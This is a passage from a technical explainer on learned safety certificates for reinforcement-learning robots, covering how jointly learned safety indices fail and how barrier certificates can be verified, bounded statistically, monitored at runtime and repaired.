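| Three-coefficient index | One family of curves in distance and closing speed | Measurements of both, and the policy's transitions | Putting the coefficients into an analytic rule, if the machine's limits are known |
| Neural barrier certificate | Sets of almost any shape | Examples of unsafe states, and the policy's transitions | Looking for violations throughout the certified set |
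| Safety value function | In principle, the largest set that can be certified | A margin g for every state, and long stretches of experience | The same, or comparison with a grid solution for small systems |
| Q-CBF | In principle, the largest set that withstands the disturbance | A simulator that can apply any permitted disturbance | The same, plus a test of the learned disturbance policy |
| Receding-horizon critic | The chance of failure within H steps | Enough failures to learn from | Comparing predictions with what happened H steps later |

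For a wheeled robot among round obstacles, the extra flexibility mainly saves space and increases speed, as the car's gap of 0.625 metres instead of 1 shows. A walking robot may need that flexibility, because whether a quadruped is about to fall depends on its joints, its speed and its contact with the ground, and no known two-variable formula captures this.

The formula's rigidity helps when data are scarce, as long as the formula has the right form. A violation at one speed changes k, which changes the index at every other speed. A network has to learn each region largely from examples of that region. It also needs examples of failures or near-failures to learn where danger begins, and Luo and Ma used a dynamics model to avoid this requirement.

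The biggest disadvantage of using a neural network as the safety index is that it is harder to check. Testing it at ten values of each state variable takes 100 points for the braking car, which has two state variables, and 10³⁶ for the quadruped, which has 36. An index with three coefficients can be checked by hand using a few bounds on speed and braking. The *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* combines such an index with a black-box simulator to guarantee safety even during training, which none of the network methods does.

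## Where does joint learning fail?

Researchers have measured some of these failures. Others follow from the update rules, but the published FAC-SIS runs don't show them.

### The index can satisfy its loss by becoming permissive

An index that certifies every state as safe, such as φ = −1, has a loss of zero. If the index were a neural network, the loss would not rule this out. Ma and colleagues instead use a formula that ties φ to distance and closing speed, but this helps only while σ and k stay in a suitable range. For the braking car with k = 1, any σ of −1.5 or less also certifies every state.

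The excess g = φ(s′) − max{φ(s) − η, 0} determines how training moves the coefficients. We again set η = 0 and n = 1. When the agent leaves the certified set, φ(s) ≤ 0 and φ(s′) > 0, so the excess is φ(s′). Its derivative with respect to σ is 1, and its derivative with respect to k is the closing speed after the step. Gradient descent therefore lowers σ, and also lowers k if the agent is approaching the obstacle.

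When the agent is already outside the set, σ cancels out, as in the earlier update for the braking car. The derivative with respect to k is then the change in closing speed, so gradient descent raises k if the agent brakes.

Multipliers are never negative, so no transition can raise σ, and each update of the index either lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

Suppose k = 0.5 and σ = 0, and the car is at d = 1.01 and v = 1, just inside the certified set. It brakes fully in steps of 0.1 seconds and stops at 0.51 metres, which is safe. On the way, φ rises from −0.01 to 0.115 over five steps, and no action could have prevented any of these violations. All five multipliers therefore end at the same cap, and we can simply add the slopes:

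| Transition | Excess | Slope in σ | Slope in k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the certified set | 0.035 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Next four steps together | 0.080 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Total | 0.115 | 1 | 0.5 |

k should rise to about 1, but the total slopes in σ and k are positive, so descent lowers both. The violations on this path have disappeared by the time σ is about −0.09 and k is about 0.45. The car's driving has not changed, but the index now classifies a car parked 0.41 metres from the wall as safe. Episodes that begin outside the certified set raise k instead, so whether k rises or falls depends partly on where episodes start.

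σ and k fell during the FAC-SIS experiments, which matches this drift, but σ stayed positive, so containment still held. This depended on σ starting high enough, because a run that started at σ = 0 could only have stayed at 0 or become negative.

Keeping σ from falling below zero doesn't stop k from falling too far. On the same path with σ fixed at 0, descent would lower k to about 0.15, where the violations end. The resulting index certifies the state d = 0.8, v = 1 as safe, although the car can't stop in time from there. A lower bound on k would prevent this, but the right bound is the top speed divided by the braking limit, and FAC-SIS is meant to work when the braking limit is unknown. CRABS avoids the problem by building containment into its network, but it requires a hand-written function for the unsafe states.

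### Rare states get almost no correction

If the index is infeasible at a kind of state that makes up one in 100,000 recorded transitions, and the excess there is 0.5, this adds only 0.000005 to the average loss. With the batch size of 256 that Ma and colleagues list, such a state would appear in about one of every 390 index updates. A high multiplier gives the state more weight when it appears, but the multiplier can rise only if that state is sampled.

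The problem can get worse as the policy improves, because a safer policy stays further from the boundary of the certified set and collects less data there. The replay buffer in these experiments holds 500,000 transitions, or 500 full-length episodes. Even if each of the four parallel buffers had this capacity, they would overwrite a near miss after about 2,000 episodes.

The critic and the multiplier network, unlike the three coefficients, can lose accuracy in one region alone. If a disturbance later pushes the robot back to the boundary, the policy there may rely on estimates that haven't been updated for a long time. This is an inference from how the algorithm stores and samples data, since none of the FAC-SIS experiments measured the networks' accuracy at the boundary late in training.

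One of the 100 test trajectories was infeasible, which is direct but weak evidence that an index can fail in unfamiliar states. The test covered a narrow range of situations, with one hazard and a robot that always started within 45 degrees of a fixed heading. A robot that starts among several obstacles, or facing another way, could reach quite different states.

Kushwaha and Biron list the same weakness as an open problem for Lyapunov certificates. A certificate may not be valid when a network only approximates it or when the states in deployment differ from those in training.

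A search for counterexamples can find rare states, but it needs a model to predict what happens there. Starting some episodes near the boundary works without a model but requires a simulator or a safe way to put a real robot in danger. Ju and colleagues keep old failures in a separate buffer, which preserves examples of danger, but those examples reflect the behavior of an earlier policy.

### A poor policy can damage a sound index

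Each index update relies on the current policy instead of the best one, so it can blame the index for the policy's mistakes.

For example, k = 1 and σ = 0 is a sound index for the braking car. At d = 1.55 and v = 1, φ is −0.05. Braking fully for 0.1 seconds lowers φ slightly, but an untrained policy might coast instead, which raises φ to 0.05 and takes the car out of the certified set. The slopes in σ and k are both 1, so descent lowers both. Once each has fallen by 0.025, the violation is gone, even though the policy has learned nothing about braking. No later update can raise σ to repair the damage.

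FAC-SIS reduces this risk by updating the index less often than the policy, but a bad index then stays in use longer. Ma and colleagues don't report how the algorithm behaves without these delays.

Changing the index also makes earlier learning out of date. If k rises from 0.5 to 1, a car at top speed with a gap between 1 and 1.5 metres is no longer in the certified set. Before the change it had to keep φ at or below zero, and now it only has to keep φ from rising. Until the critic Qφ and the multipliers have trained on the new requirement, they reflect the old one, and the policy follows their outdated estimates.

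An experiment with a fixed certificate shows how badly a safety mechanism can affect a critic. In *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a learner on a cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole. Near the edge of a safe region, a filter replaced the learner's action with one from a controller that steered the cart to the centre. The learner's own target was 0, 0.1 or 0.2 metres from the centre.

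Learning worked when the target was at the centre. With the other two targets, the filter intervened less often at first, but this improvement stopped after about 20,000 steps and the critic's error rose sharply. Cao and colleagues explain that the filter turns many different proposed actions into the same executed action, so the critic receives identical outcomes for different proposals and can't learn which proposal was better.

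The certificate stayed fixed in this experiment, so the conflict between the task and the filter was enough to stall learning. An index that also changes during training would add another source of error, but the experiment doesn't measure its size.

### Multipliers can dominate training

Suppose one state in a batch of 256 has no safe action and its multiplier has risen to a cap of 1,000, while the others have multipliers near 1. If the slopes are similar across states, this state contributes about four times as much to the penalty gradient as the other 255 combined. FAC-SIS then scales the whole gradient down to a length of at most 1, so the other states have little effect on the policy update.

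The multiplier also scales the index's gradient, so a robot that starts an episode certain to crash can have a large effect on the coefficients, even though no index could have prevented the crash. If the robot starts in the certified set, its leaving the set lowers σ.

A lower cap on the multipliers limits both effects, but it also lets the policy accept more violations for higher reward. These effects follow from the gradients, but the FAC-SIS experiments don't report how the multipliers changed during training.

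### The certified set can become too small to learn from

A certificate can also become too cautious. Suppose an early policy brakes at only half strength, so the car needs 1 metre to stop from top speed instead of 0.5. A neural barrier function trained on this policy learns to require a gap of 1.5 metres. If the agent then stays inside the certified set, it never drives at top speed with a gap of 1.2 metres. It therefore never collects data showing that full braking would be enough, and the certificate appears correct.

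The published runs don't isolate this loop, but they do show that too much caution reduces performance. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares several fixed values of k in one Safety Gym environment with four hazards. At a sampled unsafe state, a distance-only index left no safe action, and raising k in the full formula gave the robot more actions that met the constraint. But the average return fell as k rose, because the robot had to stay farther from the hazards. The paper concludes that the best k is the smallest one that leaves a safe action in every state.

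CRABS penalises a shrinking certified set and sends its agent to explore near that set's boundary. This exploration is safe only if the certificate and the model are accurate there.

### The agent can crash before the index is accurate

FAC-SIS can't correct a coefficient until the agent has broken the safe action constraint, and the agent may reach an unsafe state in the same episode. Its zero-violation results don't cover this early part of training.

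Methods that avoid violations from the first step rely on outside knowledge. CRABS starts from a tested policy, and the implicit safe set algorithm starts from a finished safety index and a simulator. Using the simulator to search for a safe action can be slow. With the experiments' settings and no parallel computing, the search took an average of 0.076 seconds for a simple robot with two control inputs and 0.461 seconds for a four-legged robot with twelve. In a separate timing test, simulation took up almost all of the search time. The safety guarantee also holds on a real robot only if the simulator predicts the robot's motion accurately. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* leaves errors in learned simulators to future work.

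Cao and colleagues start from a controller that they have already certified. An engineer uses a model of the machine to compute a simple feedback controller and an ellipsoid of states in which this controller keeps the machine safe. Their method, AutoSafe, then blends the two actions:

executed action = (1 − w)·learned action + w·safe action

The weight w depends on the safety margin m, which is 1 well inside the region and 0 at its boundary:

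w = (exp(p·(1 − m)) − 1)/(exp(p) − 1)

At the boundary, the safe controller's weight w is 1, so it takes over completely. A larger p makes w rise later. Halfway to the boundary, w is 0.38 if p = 1 but only 0.08 if p = 5. Blending also reduces random exploration near danger. At w = 0.38, the variance of the exploration noise falls to about 39% of its normal value.

AutoSafe trains p together with the policy, so reward can push p towards later intervention. When the researchers moved the cart-pole's target further from the point the safe controller preferred, the learned p rose. This resembles the drift towards a permissive index, but it can do less harm because training can't move the boundary at which the safe controller takes over.

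The researchers compared AutoSafe with seven other methods on four simulated tasks, with five runs per task. The tasks were balancing a cart-pole, regulating blood glucose, flying a quadrotor to a goal and moving a four-legged robot over uneven ground. The table gives the average number of violations for every method except one that shapes the reward.

| Method | Use of a safe controller or certificate | Cart-pole | Glucose | Quadrotor | Quadruped |
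|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | None | 74.4 | 24.4 | 2,437 | 1,896 |
| Lagrangian | None | 99.2 | 23.6 | 262,756 | 17,825 |
| CBF filter | Corrects actions with a barrier function | 43.8 | 13.4 | 877 | 17,502 |
| Residual | Adds a learned action to the safe one | 16.4 | 47.8 | 1,259 | 523 |
| AdaLam | Blends the actions with a weight trained for reward | 39.8 | 0 | 47,150 | 961 |
| SimplexRL | Switches to the safe action near the boundary | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.2 |
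| AutoSafe | Blends the actions according to the safety margin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Residual and AdaLam both had a safe controller, but neither forced it to take over near the boundary, and both had many violations. SimplexRL forced the switch and was nearly as safe as AutoSafe on three of the tasks. Its main weakness was learning. On the quadrotor task, it earned an average return of 17.5, compared with 740.8 for AutoSafe. But it earned slightly more than AutoSafe on the glucose task, and on the quadruped task their returns were too close to rank, given the variation between runs.

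Even with zero violations in 20 runs, the true violation rate could be as high as about 14%. The researchers also trained AutoSafe on a real cart-pole, with a small computer choosing actions 50 times per second. Over three runs, the policy improved and relied less and less on the safe controller.

AutoSafe requires a model, which joint learning tries to do without. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate or overly cautious model can limit both exploration and performance. AutoSafe also doesn't learn its certificate, so it shows how to protect an agent during training but not how to discover a new index safely.

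### Two obstacles can demand opposite actions

When there are several obstacles, a common choice is to calculate a safety index for each and use the largest. Each index may be feasible by itself while the maximum is not, because an action that satisfies one constraint may violate another.

Suppose the car is 1.5 metres from the wall and driving towards it at 1 metre per second. With k = 1 and σ = 0, the index for the wall is 0, and the car must brake fully to keep it there. Another vehicle is 1 metre behind and closing at 0.5 metres per second, so its index is also 0. If that vehicle holds its speed, the car must accelerate at 0.5 m/s² or more to keep that index from rising. The car can't do both, yet the state is safe according to the combined index.

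*Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* excludes such cases by assuming that only one obstacle is critical at a time, which the paper calls easy to meet in practice. This claim is plausible for scattered, stationary obstacles, since braking usually lowers the index for everything in front of the robot, but much less plausible in traffic or a crowd.

Its experiments had no violations with either one or four obstacles, so they don't demonstrate the conflict. However, the method lost more reward when there were more obstacles. The table gives the method's return as a share of what an unconstrained learner earned in the same environment.

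| Task and obstacle size | One obstacle | Four obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, hazards of 0.05 | 108% | 96% |
| Goal, hazards of 0.15 | 101% | 90% |
| Goal, pillars of 0.15 | 106% | 97% |
| Push, hazards of 0.15 | 84% | 73% |

Kushwaha and Biron name infeasibility and deadlock as the main open problems for methods that filter actions through a barrier function. In a deadlock, the robot stays safe but can no longer make progress, for instance because every route to its goal would raise some safety index.

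A network that takes in the positions and speeds of all the obstacles could learn that the car between the wall and the other vehicle is in danger. But it would need examples of many combinations of obstacles, and each added obstacle would make the network harder to check.

### Noise can disappear into the average

Ma and colleagues assume that each action has one possible outcome. If outcomes are random, FAC-SIS can treat a state as solved when it isn't.

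With k = 1, full braking from d = 1.5 and v = 1 changes φ from 0 to −0.005 in one step. If random variation in the next state gives φ a standard deviation of 0.01, the car leaves the certified set in about 31% of such steps. But a critic trained on the recorded outcomes learns their average, which is still −0.005, so the multiplier falls to zero and neither the policy nor the index receives further correction.

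A safety margin helps, but it has to be large. If the average outcome were −0.02, which is two standard deviations below the limit, the car would leave the set in 2.3% of such steps. Over 100 steps this close to the boundary, the chance of leaving at least once would be about 90%. A margin of three standard deviations would reduce that chance to about 13%, but would keep the car further from the obstacle.

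Sensor errors can be larger. Suppose the robot measures distance to within 1 centimetre and estimates its closing speed from two readings 0.1 seconds apart. The speed can then be wrong by up to 0.2 metres per second, which makes φ wrong by up to 0.21 when k = 1. Comparing readings a second apart cuts the speed error from noise to 0.02 metres per second, but gives the average speed over the past second. If the car has been accelerating at 1 metre per second every second, this average is 0.5 metres per second too low, so the index understates the danger.

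The Safety Gym robots had a simulated speed sensor as well as distance sensors, so the FAC-SIS results don't show how the method copes with such errors.

Hidden obstacles cause a different kind of failure. The index may be low because the visible road is clear, then jump when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. More training on the same observations won't reveal whether someone is behind a particular van. The robot would have to slow down near places where people could be hidden, so the index must depend on which areas the robot can't see, as well as on distance and speed. Kushwaha and Biron consider partial observation and high-dimensional systems the main barriers to wider use of certificate-based methods.

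### The machine or its timing can change

An index can also fail because the controller reacts too slowly. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows this with a simulated robot that moved in steps of 0.01 seconds. The index jumped to a large positive value partway through the run when the algorithm chose actions as if each step lasted 0.00001 seconds, but fell steadily to below zero when the algorithm used the true step length.

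The constant σ provides the margin for such delays, so as σ drifts down in FAC-SIS, the index allows for less delay. For a robot that must stay 0.5 metres from an obstacle, the learned coefficients leave a margin of about 0.09 metres at rest. If the robot closes the gap at up to 1 metre per second, the rule in the implicit safe set paper requires it to act at least once every 0.09 seconds.

If the machine changes during training, joint learning can adjust the index in the wrong direction. In the earlier wet-road example, weaker braking meant k had to rise from 1 to 1.25. But a car that obeyed the old index would first leave the certified set while braking at full force. Adding up the slopes along its path as before gives 1 for σ and about 0.8 for k, so gradient descent lowers both when the car needs a larger margin. No published FAC-SIS experiment changes the dynamics during training, so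 this remains a prediction.

Re-tuning the index from measured changes in the machine avoids this error, but requires equations of motion and sensors for the quantities that change. AutoSafe has a similar limit. Cao and colleagues adapted its safe region to moving obstacles in additional cart-pole and quadrotor experiments, but they write that disturbances may require the safe controller itself to adapt while the machine runs.

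## How can a learned certificate be checked?

Even a training loss of zero leaves the states between the samples untested, and the safety proof fails if the agent reaches a single state where the certificate's conditions don't hold.

A certificate that passes a test on fresh samples can still fail in many episodes. Suppose the one-step condition holds at all of 10,000 new states drawn at random from those the agent visits. With 95% confidence, the condition fails at no more than about 0.03% of such states. But if failures were independent, up to 26% of 1,000-step episodes could still contain one. The training states are weaker evidence than fresh ones, because training adjusted the certificate to fit them. The grid search for infeasible FAC-SIS states did not check between its grid points, and a search for counterexamples during training can also miss some.

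The checks that can replace the training loss depend on what the designer knows about the system. If the designer has the equations of motion, a proof can cover every state. If only a simulator is available, new runs can put an upper bound on the probability of failure. Once the machine is in use, its recorded motion can show that the certificate no longer matches how it behaves.

### Proof when the equations of motion are known

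Many neural certificates are built from ReLU neurons, which output max{0, z} for an input z. A neuron is off when it outputs zero and on when it outputs its input unchanged. As long as no neuron switches between off and on, the network is a linear function plus a constant. The network therefore divides the state space into flat-sided regions, each with its own linear formula.

We can see this with the braking car, a policy of full braking, and a certificate with one such neuron:

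h = d − 0.5 − 0.5·v − 0.5·max{0, v − 0.5}

Below 0.5 metres per second the neuron is off and h = d − 0.5 − 0.5·v. Above that speed it is on and h = d − 0.25 − v. Under full braking, h changes at the rate 0.5 − v in the slow region and 1 − v in the fast one. Neither rate is negative within its region, so the car can't leave the certified set. If we lower the last coefficient to 0.4, the rate in the fast region becomes 0.9 − v, which is −0.1 at top speed. The state d = 1.2, v = 1 is then a counterexample on the boundary.

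As in the sum-of-squares method, checking the boundary is enough because the motion is continuous. Nagumo's theorem covers smooth boundaries, but this one has a corner at v = 0.5, where h has no single slope. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, prove a version that allows corners. The certified set is forward invariant if and only if, in every region that contains a full-sized piece of the boundary, the motion doesn't decrease that region's formula for h anywhere on the piece. At a corner, the motion must pass this test for each of those regions that meet there. Where ten regions meet, an earlier exact method had to examine all 1,023 combinations of them, while the new condition needs at most ten checks.

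The algorithm starts with one point where h is positive and one where it is negative, and repeatedly halves the line segment between them until it finds a region on the boundary. It then follows the boundary from region to region through shared faces until it finds no new regions. This finds the whole boundary if the boundary is connected.

In each region, the algorithm looks for the boundary state where h falls fastest. If the equations of motion are linear, a standard solver finds this state exactly. Otherwise, a numerical search may miss it, but any state the search finds where h falls disproves the certificate. If the search finds no such state, Ren and colleagues use dReal, a solver that tries to prove that none exists. A proof from dReal is conclusive. If dReal instead reports that a violation exists within a small numerical tolerance, the certificate may still be valid.

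Ren and colleagues reached a definite answer for all 24 certificates they tested:

| System | State variables | Certificates | Found invalid | Fastest and slowest check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 4 seconds, 13 minutes |
| Complex | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 seconds, 5.5 hours |
| Linear4d | 4 | 7 | 2 | 8 seconds, 6.3 hours |
| Decay | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 minutes, 8.6 hours |

The earlier method could verify only five of these certificates, all for the two-dimensional system. When both methods finished, the earlier one was slower in all but one case.

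The slowest check involved a network with only 24 hidden neurons. The number of regions on the boundary grows quickly with both neurons and state variables, and the quadruped in the earlier experiments has 36 state variables, far beyond the range of these checks. The method also treats the machine and its policy as one fixed system. If the policy is a neural network, its formula becomes part of the equations of motion and makes the check harder. Every update to the policy changes those equations, so the earlier proof no longer applies.

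### Training until the loss is a proof

The usual way to get a verified certificate is to train, verify, add any counterexamples to the data and train again. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the verification into the loss. The training method passes whole sets of states through the network and calculates bounds on the output.

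For example, suppose the car starts with a gap of 2 to 3 metres and a speed of 0 to 1 metre per second. The index φ = 0.5 − d + v then lies between −2.5 and −0.5. This one calculation shows that all of the infinitely many starting states are in the certified set.

Bounds for a neural network are harder to keep tight because the same input affects the output through many paths. If x lies between 0 and 1 and we bound the two terms of x − x separately, we get a range of −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Kranzlmüller and colleagues reduce this error with zonotopes, shapes that represent how different quantities depend on the same inputs.

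With B positive at unsafe states, like a safety index, their loss is the sum of three parts:

- max{0, ε − the lower bound on B over the unsafe states}
- max{0, the upper bound on B over the starting states}
- for each piece of the boundary, max{0, ε + the upper bound on the rate of change of B}

Here ε is a small positive margin. The boundary moves whenever the weights change, so the algorithm has to find it again at every training step. It splits the state space into pieces and discards those where the bounds rule out B = 0. The remaining pieces contain the whole boundary, and usually some states near it.

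If the loss is zero, B is positive at every unsafe state, zero or negative at every starting state, and falling everywhere on the boundary. B is then a valid certificate, and training can stop. B can still be valid if the loss is positive, because the bounds may be too loose.

Set-based training produced a valid certificate in all 130 runs, which covered 13 benchmarks with two to nine state variables and ten random initialisations each. Average times ranged from 0.5 to 19 seconds. FOSSIL, a tool that alternates training and verification, succeeded in 70% of runs on a six-dimensional linear system and 80% on an eight-dimensional one. On the eight-dimensional system it took 47.7 seconds on average, compared with 1.0 for set-based training. But FOSSIL was faster on four of the 13 benchmarks, including one where it took 0.1 seconds and set-based training took 19.

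The perfect success rate also depended on choosing a suitable network for each benchmark. In a separate comparison of settings, the smallest network succeeded in every run on a four-dimensional linear system, while the deepest succeeded in 30% to 50% of runs. On a system with exponential terms, the smallest network never succeeded, and the best tested setting succeeded in 90% of runs.

Set-based training needs the equations of motion, which Kranzlmüller and colleagues kept fixed. Learning the certificate and the policy together would require passing sets of states through a policy that is also changing, which they didn't test.

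### Counting failures when only a simulator is available

A designer without equations for the system can still run the trained policy many times and count failures. Singh and Easwaran (2024), in *PAS*, turn this count into a guarantee for a fixed policy. Their simulator returns a cost at every step, and a run fails if its discounted total cost exceeds a chosen limit. After N runs with k failures, they fit a barrier function, linear in the state variables, to the runs that didn't fail.

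The guarantee comes from scenario optimisation, which replaces a constraint that should hold with high probability by the same constraint on N random samples. Its conclusion is called "probably approximately" safe. With confidence 1 − β, the probability that a new run fails is at most ε. Singh and Easwaran calculate

ε = (k + L + √(L² + 2kL))/N, where L = ln(1/β)

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 runs fail and we want 99.999% confidence. Then β = 0.00001, L is about 11.5, and

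ε = (10 + 11.5 + 19.0)/10,000 ≈ 0.41%

The observed failure rate was 0.1%, so the guaranteed bound is about four times the observed rate. One failure in 1,000 runs gives the same observed rate but an ε of 2.5%. If no run fails, the formula becomes 2L/N, and limiting the failure probability to 0.1% takes about 23,000 runs. High confidence requires far fewer additional runs than a low failure rate. Raising confidence from 99% to 99.999% multiplies the number of failure-free runs needed by 2.5, while lowering ε tenfold multiplies it by ten.

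This formula is slightly too optimistic for a fitted barrier function. The theorem behind it requires a larger ε for each additional fitted coefficient. The formula matches the case of one coefficient, but the barrier in Singh and Easwaran's navigation task has five. Applying the full theorem to the example above gives about 0.48% instead of 0.41%. With one coefficient, the theorem is the ordinary upper limit on a failure rate after N independent trials, which doesn't require a barrier function. Most of the guarantee therefore comes from the count of failures, and the barrier mainly describes where the successful runs go.

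Singh and Easwaran tested two policies on each of three tasks, one trained for longer than the other. Using 10,000 runs, they found with 99.999% confidence that the longer-trained policies had a probability of staying within the cost limit of at least 99.7% in navigation, 98.4% on a cart-pole task and 82.4% on a mountain-car task. For the policies trained for less time, the guaranteed minimum probabilities were between 14% and 33%.

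In the navigation task, however, each unsafe step cost 10 and the limit was 20, so a run could spend two steps in the unsafe region and stay within the limit. The barrier region of the better policy contained 2,431 recorded unsafe states, so it fails the containment condition. The method limits accumulated cost but does not provide a valid certificate in the sense used here.

### Upper and lower limits, and what a policy update does to them

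*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) fits two barriers to the same runs, one strict and one lenient. These come with lower and upper limits on the probability that the policy breaks its safety constraint. A wide gap between the limits means the runs leave that probability very uncertain.

The states between the two barriers are the ones whose safety is in doubt. A network that compresses images of the environment into short codes identifies these states, and the algorithm then resumes training from starting positions that are likely to lead to them. The researchers tested this on a simulated four-legged robot called Ant and on a cart-pole, with 1,000 runs and 99.9% confidence:

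| Task | Limits before further training | Limits after |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 11% to 41% | 9% to 18% |
| Cart-pole | 21% to 48% | 10% to 15% |

Ordinary further training left the limits at 20% to 45% for Ant and 21% to 43% for the cart-pole. The closest competing method, which trains the policy against an adversary, reached 9% to 24% for Ant and 10% to 19% for the cart-pole. Choosing uncertain states therefore seems to help, but a policy that may still fail in 15% of runs is far from safe.

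The limits may also be too low. For a certificate with one coefficient and no observed failures, the formula that Prashant and Easwaran print gives a limit of zero on the failure probability, even after a single run. According to the theorem they derive it from, the limit should be at least 0.7% after 1,000 runs. The error matters less when there are many failures.

Both papers assume that the test runs resemble the runs the machine will make in use. A policy update breaks this assumption, because the test runs were made with the old policy. If the old policy always passed an obstacle on the left and the new one passes it on the right, the 10,000 runs contain no data about the right-hand side.

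Even a small policy update can greatly raise the probability of failure. Suppose the old and new policies can share random numbers so that, in every state, they choose the same action at least 99.9% of the time. Over 1,000 steps, the chance that they match at every step could be as low as 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the failure probability could rise by as much as 63 percentage points. The rise is usually smaller, but tests of the old policy can't rule out one this large.

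With an algorithm such as FAC-SIS, the designer has to freeze both the index and the policy before running the tests. A designer who tests several versions needs fresh runs for each and has to account for the greater chance that one passes by luck. With β = 0.00001 per test, the confidence that 100 tests are all correct is at least 99.9%.

### Testing the certificate while the machine runs

A certificate that was valid in the simulator can fail on the real machine because the floor is slippery or the motor is worn. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests the certificate against the states the machine passes through, without a model of its motion.

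For systems with random outcomes, the certificate can be a barrier function B. B is never negative, it is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and its expected value after the next step is never higher than its present value. If these conditions hold, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most the value of B at the start. The designer can build in the first two conditions because they concern only the function. The third depends on how the system moves, so the monitor tests it.

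The monitor works like a gambler who bets that B will rise. It starts each episode with a score of 1. Before each step it chooses a stake λ, and after the step it multiplies the score by

1 + λ·(B(next state) − B(state))

The score rises and falls with B. The stake must be between 0 and 1/B(state). Since B is never negative, this limit keeps the score from falling below zero.

If the certificate is correct, B isn't expected to rise, so each factor has an expected value of at most 1 and the bets make no profit on average. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm and stops betting as soon as the score reaches 1/α. The expected final score is still at most 1, because no rule for stopping can make unfavourable bets profitable. In episodes with an alarm, the final score is at least 1/α, and in the others it is at least 0. So

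P(alarm)·(1/α) ≤ 1, which gives P(alarm) ≤ α

This is Ville's inequality. It holds even though the monitor checks the score after every step, whereas an ordinary statistical test becomes less reliable if someone keeps checking until the result looks significant.

The stake is the sum of recent changes in B divided by the sum of their squares, with older changes counting for less. It is capped at 1/B(state) or a fixed maximum, whichever is smaller. If the sum of recent changes is negative, the monitor doesn't bet. The table uses the paper's settings, in which each step reduces the weight of earlier changes by 8% and the maximum stake is 100. With α = 0.05, an alarm requires a score of 20.

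| Step | B before | B after | Stake λ | Factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 25 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 30.5 | 1.92 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 16.7 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 8.3 | 2 | 11.5 |
| 7 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 4.2 | 2 | 23.0 |

The monitor raises the alarm at step 7, while B is still below 1. It doesn't bet at step 1 because it has no earlier changes to base a bet on.

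### An alarm is not a prediction of an accident

The monitor detects that the certificate's condition is failing, but, as Cao and colleagues stress, it doesn't predict that the machine is about to reach an unsafe state. Suppose B climbs steadily from 0.1 to 1, where the machine enters an unsafe state. B has grown tenfold, and the limit on the stake means that the score can grow by at most the same factor during a steady climb. The score therefore reaches at most 10, and no alarm sounds.

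No monitor could catch every episode that ends in an unsafe state while keeping the false-alarm rate at 5%. A correct certificate with a starting value of 0.1 allows up to 10% of episodes to end in an unsafe state, so a monitor that sounded an alarm in all of them could raise a false alarm in 10% of episodes. B may also drift upwards and cause an alarm while the machine stays well away from danger.

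The designer can also change the threshold during an episode. In the paper's default setting, the threshold starts at about 55 times 1/α and falls to 1/α by step 400. This prevents brief disturbances at the start from causing alarms, but in the example above the threshold at step 7 would be about 1,000, so no alarm would occur. A threshold that starts below 1/α detects problems sooner but no longer keeps the false-alarm probability below α.

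The score returns to 1 at the start of each episode, so the guarantee applies to one episode at a time. At α = 0.05, a correct certificate could cause about five false alarms in 100 episodes. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 100 episodes below 5%, the designer would have to raise the threshold from 20 to 2,000, which would make real faults harder to detect.

Cao and colleagues tested the monitor on three simulated random systems, with both valid and invalid certificates. They also applied it to a vision-language-action policy, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Fewer runs became unsafe when an alarm triggered a response planned in advance. Evaluating the barrier and updating the score took 0.43 milliseconds per step on average, which is fast enough for most robots. The benefit depends on having a safe response ready, since the alarm doesn't change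 what the machine does.

In the deterministic setting that Ma and colleagues assume, this betting is unnecessary, because a single step that breaks the safe action constraint already shows that the policy doesn't comply with the index in that state.

### Repairing a certificate after the environment changes

If someone puts a new obstacle in a robot's workspace, the old certificate may label states inside that obstacle as safe. Retraining everything is slow, and most of the old certificate may still be right. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws a box around the new obstacle and changes the certificate and policy only inside it.

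The repair has up to three stages:

1. Keep the policy and recompute only the last layer of the certificate network. The certificate's value is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so its conditions are linear in the weights. A standard solver can find weights that meet them all, or the smallest total violation if none exist.
2. If some violation remains, change the policy to reduce it, and solve for the best weights again after each change.
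3. If this takes too long, retrain both networks, but only inside the box.

The second stage is a form of joint learning, but its stopping rule differs from that of FAC-SIS. FAC-SIS lowers an average violation over visited states, while this method accepts a certificate only when the total violation is zero on a grid that covers the box. The check also includes a margin for the states between grid points. Suppose the violation can change by at most 3 per unit of distance and every state is within 0.01 of a grid point. If the condition holds with 0.03 to spare at every grid point, it holds everywhere in the box.

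Two certificates that are each correct in their own region can still fail where the regions meet. Lv and colleagues therefore calculate the states from which the robot can cross the edge of the box, and check that the certificate's condition also holds for steps into and out of the box.

They tested the method on four control tasks with up to two hours for full retraining:

| Task | First obstacle: full retraining | First obstacle: repair | Third obstacle: repair |
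|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 s | 68 s | 14 s |
| B2 | 1,310 s | 50 s | 11 s |
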